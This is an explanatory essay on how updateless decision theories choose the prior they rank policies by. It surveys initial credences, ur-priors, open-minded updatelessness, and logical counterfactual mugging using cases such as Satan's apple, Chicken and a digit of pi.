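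Under this rule, less depends on the agent's prior, but she still needs one. Anna and Ben still need a credence in iron from before the probe landed. The agent also has to know what each predictor holds fixed, which may be very little if the predictor studied her before she was born.

### Credences at the start of life

Meacham has the agent use the first credences she ever had. He called his theory committal decision theory in 2009, and philosophers now know it as cohesive decision theory. The agent compares comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. A decision problem includes her credences and utilities at the time, so a strategy can respond to what she has learned. The value of a strategy S is

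the sum, over every world w, of ic(w given S) × iu(w),

where ic stands for her initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. A causal version replaces the conditional credence with one about what S would bring about. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

Meacham designed the rule for agents who can't bind themselves. In one of his cases, taken from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, making infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, a loss she values at 10. One more piece never changes whether the total is infinite, so accepting looks better every time. She therefore takes the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Under Meacham's rule, she does what she would have bound herself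 to do if she could, such as taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping. She needs neither willpower nor an actual earlier commitment to do this.

The difficulty is that a newborn presumably has no credences about coins or asteroids, and her first opinions about them may be silly. Her first utilities are no better as a guide. Meacham mentions an agent who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. His formula would require her to spend her whole life promoting happiness.

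He also gives a variant that uses the agent's current utilities and an average of the initial credences she thinks she may have had. She can apply this without remembering her infancy, but even a slight suspicion about her initial credence can then change what she does. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that she began with a credence of one half in heads, and a 98% chance that she began at zero. The average is 1%, which is just above 1/101, so she pays the stranger.

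For some problems, even the credences an agent has at the start of its life are the wrong prior. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, imagines a creator who wants flowers planted and makes an agent only if she will predictably plant them. She would rather not plant them, but she prefers planting them to never existing. If she begins life certain that she exists, her first credences give her no reason to plant anything. To choose the policy that gets her created, she needs a prior on which her existence is uncertain.

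### An idealised ur-prior

A theory can refer to such a standpoint even though nobody has ever occupied it. Meacham suggests in a footnote that the initial credences in his formula could be ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence, rather than those of a real infant. They could also be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines ur-priors as part of a theory of belief, in which an agent's credences at any time should equal her ur-prior conditional on her total evidence. On one reading, the ur-prior represents her evidential standards, meaning what she takes any given body of evidence to support. An agent who updates can form her beliefs this way and then act on them. An updateless agent can form her beliefs the same way, but she ranks policies with the ur-prior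 itself.

An ur-prior lets an agent correct old mistakes. Suppose someone starts with 50% credence in a hypothesis and receives evidence that favours it by 9 to 1. She should move to 90%, but she mistakenly moves to 60%. Then she receives a second, equally strong piece of evidence. If she conditionalises on it from 60%, she reaches 93%, and her mistake persists. If she returns to her ur-prior and conditionalises on both pieces, she reaches 98.8%.

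Meacham makes a similar point about violations of principles such as David Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances. If Ben's first credence that a coin he knew to be fair would land heads was 0.5%, a rule that uses his actual first credences would make him refuse the stranger for the rest of his life. An ur-prior that satisfied the principle would assign heads 50%, and he would pay.

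The right ur-prior is much less clear when there are no known chances. As Meacham notes, objective Bayesians think that everyone should have the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow it to differ from person to person. On the subjective view, Anna and Ben may disagree permanently without either being at fault. The objective view requires working out how likely an asteroid is to be iron without any evidence at all.

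An ur-prior also makes the agent easier to mug. At these stakes, the stranger only needs a falsehood that she would have given more than a 1% chance before she knew anything. There must be many such falsehoods, so the less information her prior reflects, the more strangers she has to pay.

Another response is to deny that the prior describes how likely anything is. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports a common view in which probability multiplied by utility forms a "caring measure" over worlds. On this view, Anna may care more than Ben about what happens in worlds where the asteroid is iron, and neither has made a mistake. The essay expresses doubts about this view. Even if it is right, it doesn't help Anna decide how much to care about a world she knows isn't actual.

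### The credences of the day she stopped updating

A more modest proposal is for the agent to use the credences she held when she adopted her policy. She actually held these credences, and they reflect everything she had learned by then.

There is also a good argument for adopting the policy on that day. Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule would recommend itself, and Meacham shows that EDT sometimes fails to. If an EDT agent could choose a rule before facing the transparent boxes, she would choose one that requires leaving the $1,000 behind. But she makes this choice with her current credences, so it gives her a reason to keep using those in future rather than go back to the ones she had in infancy.

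The weakness of this proposal is that too much depends on when the agent adopts its policy. If Anna adopts hers an hour before the probe lands, she will pay the stranger, but if she adopts it an hour later, her prior for iron is close to zero and she will keep her $100. The asteroid and the stranger's offer are the same either way. Someone who thinks she should pay because the stranger would have rewarded her for it can hardly accept that an hour's delay changes what she should do.

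She also has to decide how long to wait before adopting a policy. If she adopts one early, she knows less when she chooses it, but if she waits, she may learn something that she would have done better not to act on. In the discussion of his essay, Soto argues that no rule can settle this independently of her beliefs. She has to decide in advance which information her acts should depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

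### Possibilities she had not thought of

The agent may not have thought of everything that matters when she adopts her policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver are heading towards each other. He moves first, but he predicts her response perfectly and does whatever is best for him given that response. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves and he drives on, and nothing if he swerves and she drives on. Her best policy is to drive on no matter what he does, because he will foresee this and swerve.

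Then she sees him drive on, which was impossible according to her prior. It occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the thought, keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what credence she should have given to such drivers if she had thought of them at the outset. She then follows the policy that is best by this revised prior.

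| Revised prior for a driver who never swerves | Value of always driving on | Value of swerving if he drives on | What she does on seeing him drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −1 | drives on |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | drives on |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | swerves |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | swerves |

Alice switches to swerving at a prior of 10%. An agent who updated would swerve in every row, because she can see that the other driver is driving on. The open-minded Alice revises her prior only to include the new possibility, and then chooses without updating on what she sees. With a revised prior of 5%, she drives on even though a driver who could be deterred would already have swerved. Open-mindedness therefore protects her from possibilities she overlooked, but not from those she considers and finds unlikely.

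It also lets other people exploit her. Suppose her revised prior would be 20%. An ordinary driver can foresee that if he drives on, she will think of drivers who never swerve and then swerve herself. So he drives on, and she loses 1. If the thought could never have occurred to her, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues describe a second version of their theory, in which the agent refuses to change her policy if others could exploit the change. By the revised prior of 20%, this version has an expected loss of 2 instead of 1, and they prefer the exploitable version. When a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that a revocable commitment gives up value, they replied that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense.

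She still has to decide what the revised prior should be. A popular suggestion, reverse Bayesianism, is that she keep the ratios between her old credences. If she thought fog twice as likely as a strike to have made the ferry late, and a new explanation deserves 10%, she moves to 60% for fog and 30% for a strike. But a new idea can also change those ratios. If she learns that dockers sometimes strike in sympathy with other workers, a strike should become more likely relative to fog. Macé and colleagues cite work by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson that rejects the rule as a general norm for this kind of reason.

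If an agent updates, later evidence may correct a badly chosen weight. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, study whether agents who add hypotheses over time converge on the truth. Even if they do, the open-minded Alice would not benefit when she chooses, because she ranks her policies with the weight she assigned at the start.

A comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* explains that the original proposal let an agent revise her prior after reflecting on the principles for setting priors, as well as after discovering unforeseen possibilities. This is sensible, since her early principles may have been poor, but it is easy to abuse. Once the coin has landed tails, she could persuade herself that a wiser person would have given tails 99.5%, and so keep her $100. The reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach as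 allowing "some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence", but nobody has yet said exactly which changes to allow.

The choice of prior is most dangerous when updateless agents meet each other. Suppose two drivers each think there is a 5% chance of meeting someone who never swerves, and each expects the other to foresee her policy and give way. Both decide never to swerve, so each is the kind of driver the other thought unlikely, and they crash. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) says that updateless decision theory has no conceptual tools for coordination problems like this. Demski suspects a connection with the theory's difficulties with logical and mathematical uncertainty.

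### A digit of pi

In logical counterfactual mugging, the stranger uses a distant digit of pi, say the trillionth, instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would pay if it were odd. If it is odd, he asks her for $100. Before she calculates the digit, her credence that it is even is one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. She then calculates it and finds that it is odd. Unlike a coin toss, which could have come out the other way, it is logically impossible for this digit to be even.

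To pay, she has to choose as though she hadn't done the calculation, and it is hard to say what else she should treat as unknown. Suppose the stranger had chosen the first decimal digit of pi, which is 1. She would then have to choose as though she didn't know that pi is about 3.14. Someone that ignorant might not know enough arithmetic to work out what paying is worth.

Demski's 2017 essay makes this trade-off precise. His agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its rough estimates to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the better estimates from a longer run. The agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute during the short run. With an even shorter run, the agent can pay for easier digits too, but then has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously when choosing a policy. Demski has no principled way to set the length of the run, and he calls the method "a dirty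 trick".

The same issue arises in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has much less time for calculation than the agent does. The agent can work out exactly what he forecast, so she can know what is in the opaque box before she chooses. If she acts on that knowledge, she takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this even with his limited time, so he leaves the opaque box empty. Demski's agent takes only the opaque box and finds it full, because she settles her policy before she calculates his forecast. To do well here, an agent has to ignore some of the mathematical facts she can work out, even if she doesn't care about bets on pi.

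The FDT agent in *Operationalizing FDT* refuses to pay for the digit. Hebbar's logical do-operator makes her forget only what depends on her decision function's output, and the digit doesn't. His rule against updating on observations doesn't cover a calculation in her head. If she updates on the result, she is certain that the digit is odd whether she supposes that she pays or that she refuses, and paying only loses her $100. To pay, she needs a further commitment to choose as though she had never done the calculation. (She would pay without it if she had read the digit off a calculator, since the display counts as an observation.)

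One reader of Soto's essay thinks an agent should update on every calculation and on no observation, so that she never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She will lose some money if strangers often make offers about pi, but he doubts that they will, and if they do she can look for a way to bind herself. Soto replies that there is no sharp line between what we learn by calculating and what we learn by observing, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's arguments against such a distinction. The reader doesn't see why the line is unclear for an agent with a fixed set of inputs, whose calculations are whatever she does internally.

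*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises the deeper problem that the stranger may have no coherent prediction to make. If the digit is really even, he has to work out what the agent would do if it were odd before he can decide whether to reward her. There are many ways to calculate pi, and if he supposes that only the obvious ones give an odd digit, the others will still give an even one. An agent who uses one of those other methods will notice the mismatch, conclude that she exists only in his supposition, and agree to pay because it costs her nothing real. Another agent with the same policy may use a method whose result he did alter, in which case she will find an odd digit, take herself to be real, and refuse. He therefore rewards one and not the other, although they differ only in how they calculate pi.

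The essay concludes that the problem is unfair because the stranger responds to the details of how an agent thinks instead of what she does. If so, refusing to pay counts little against Hebbar's agent. The modified Newcomb's problem is harder to dismiss as unfair, because its predictor only has to forecast what the agent will actually do.

### A standpoint she never occupied

One objection is that the agent has no reason to choose from an earlier standpoint. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares its defense of updating to the view that an agent should commit to paying the stranger if she gets the chance, but should keep her money if she was "born into" the problem. The objection is strongest against an ur-prior, which nobody has ever held. It is weaker against the credences the agent began with as an infant, which she held but did not use to decide anything. It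 is weakest against her credences on the day she adopted her policy, because she used them to make that choice.

Meacham replies to a general form of this defence. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that if a theory gives bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, the fault lies in the agents' situation rather than in the theory. Meacham thinks this is beside the point, because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. A man whom Death can predict is not helped by hearing that he would have an even chance of escaping if he carried a coin that Death couldn't predict. The defence would be fair if no rule could do better without binding, but Meacham's own rule does better in the apple case.

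People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility with current credences, the objection is circular. He prefers to judge his theory by its recommendations in particular cases. The apple case supports choosing strategies rather than single acts, but it doesn't support using initial credences. Eve could choose a strategy for all the pieces using the credences she has when Satan makes his first offer, and she would stop in time without ignoring anything she has learned. The recommendation in counterfactual mugging does depend on whether the agent keeps an old prior, but people disagree about which choice is right.

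An agent who refuses to pay the stranger is not necessarily inconsistent either. Kollin points out in the discussion of Soto's essay that she may foresee that she won't pay on tails and plan accordingly, in which case she never departs from a plan. Wei Dai answers that, before the toss, she would still turn herself into someone who pays if she could, so she doesn't endorse her own way of choosing. This is a good reason for her to change before the toss. But if she first considers this after the coin has landed tails, she no longer has a reason of her own to change, and she will keep the $100 unless she already accepts that she should choose as she would have wanted to before the toss.
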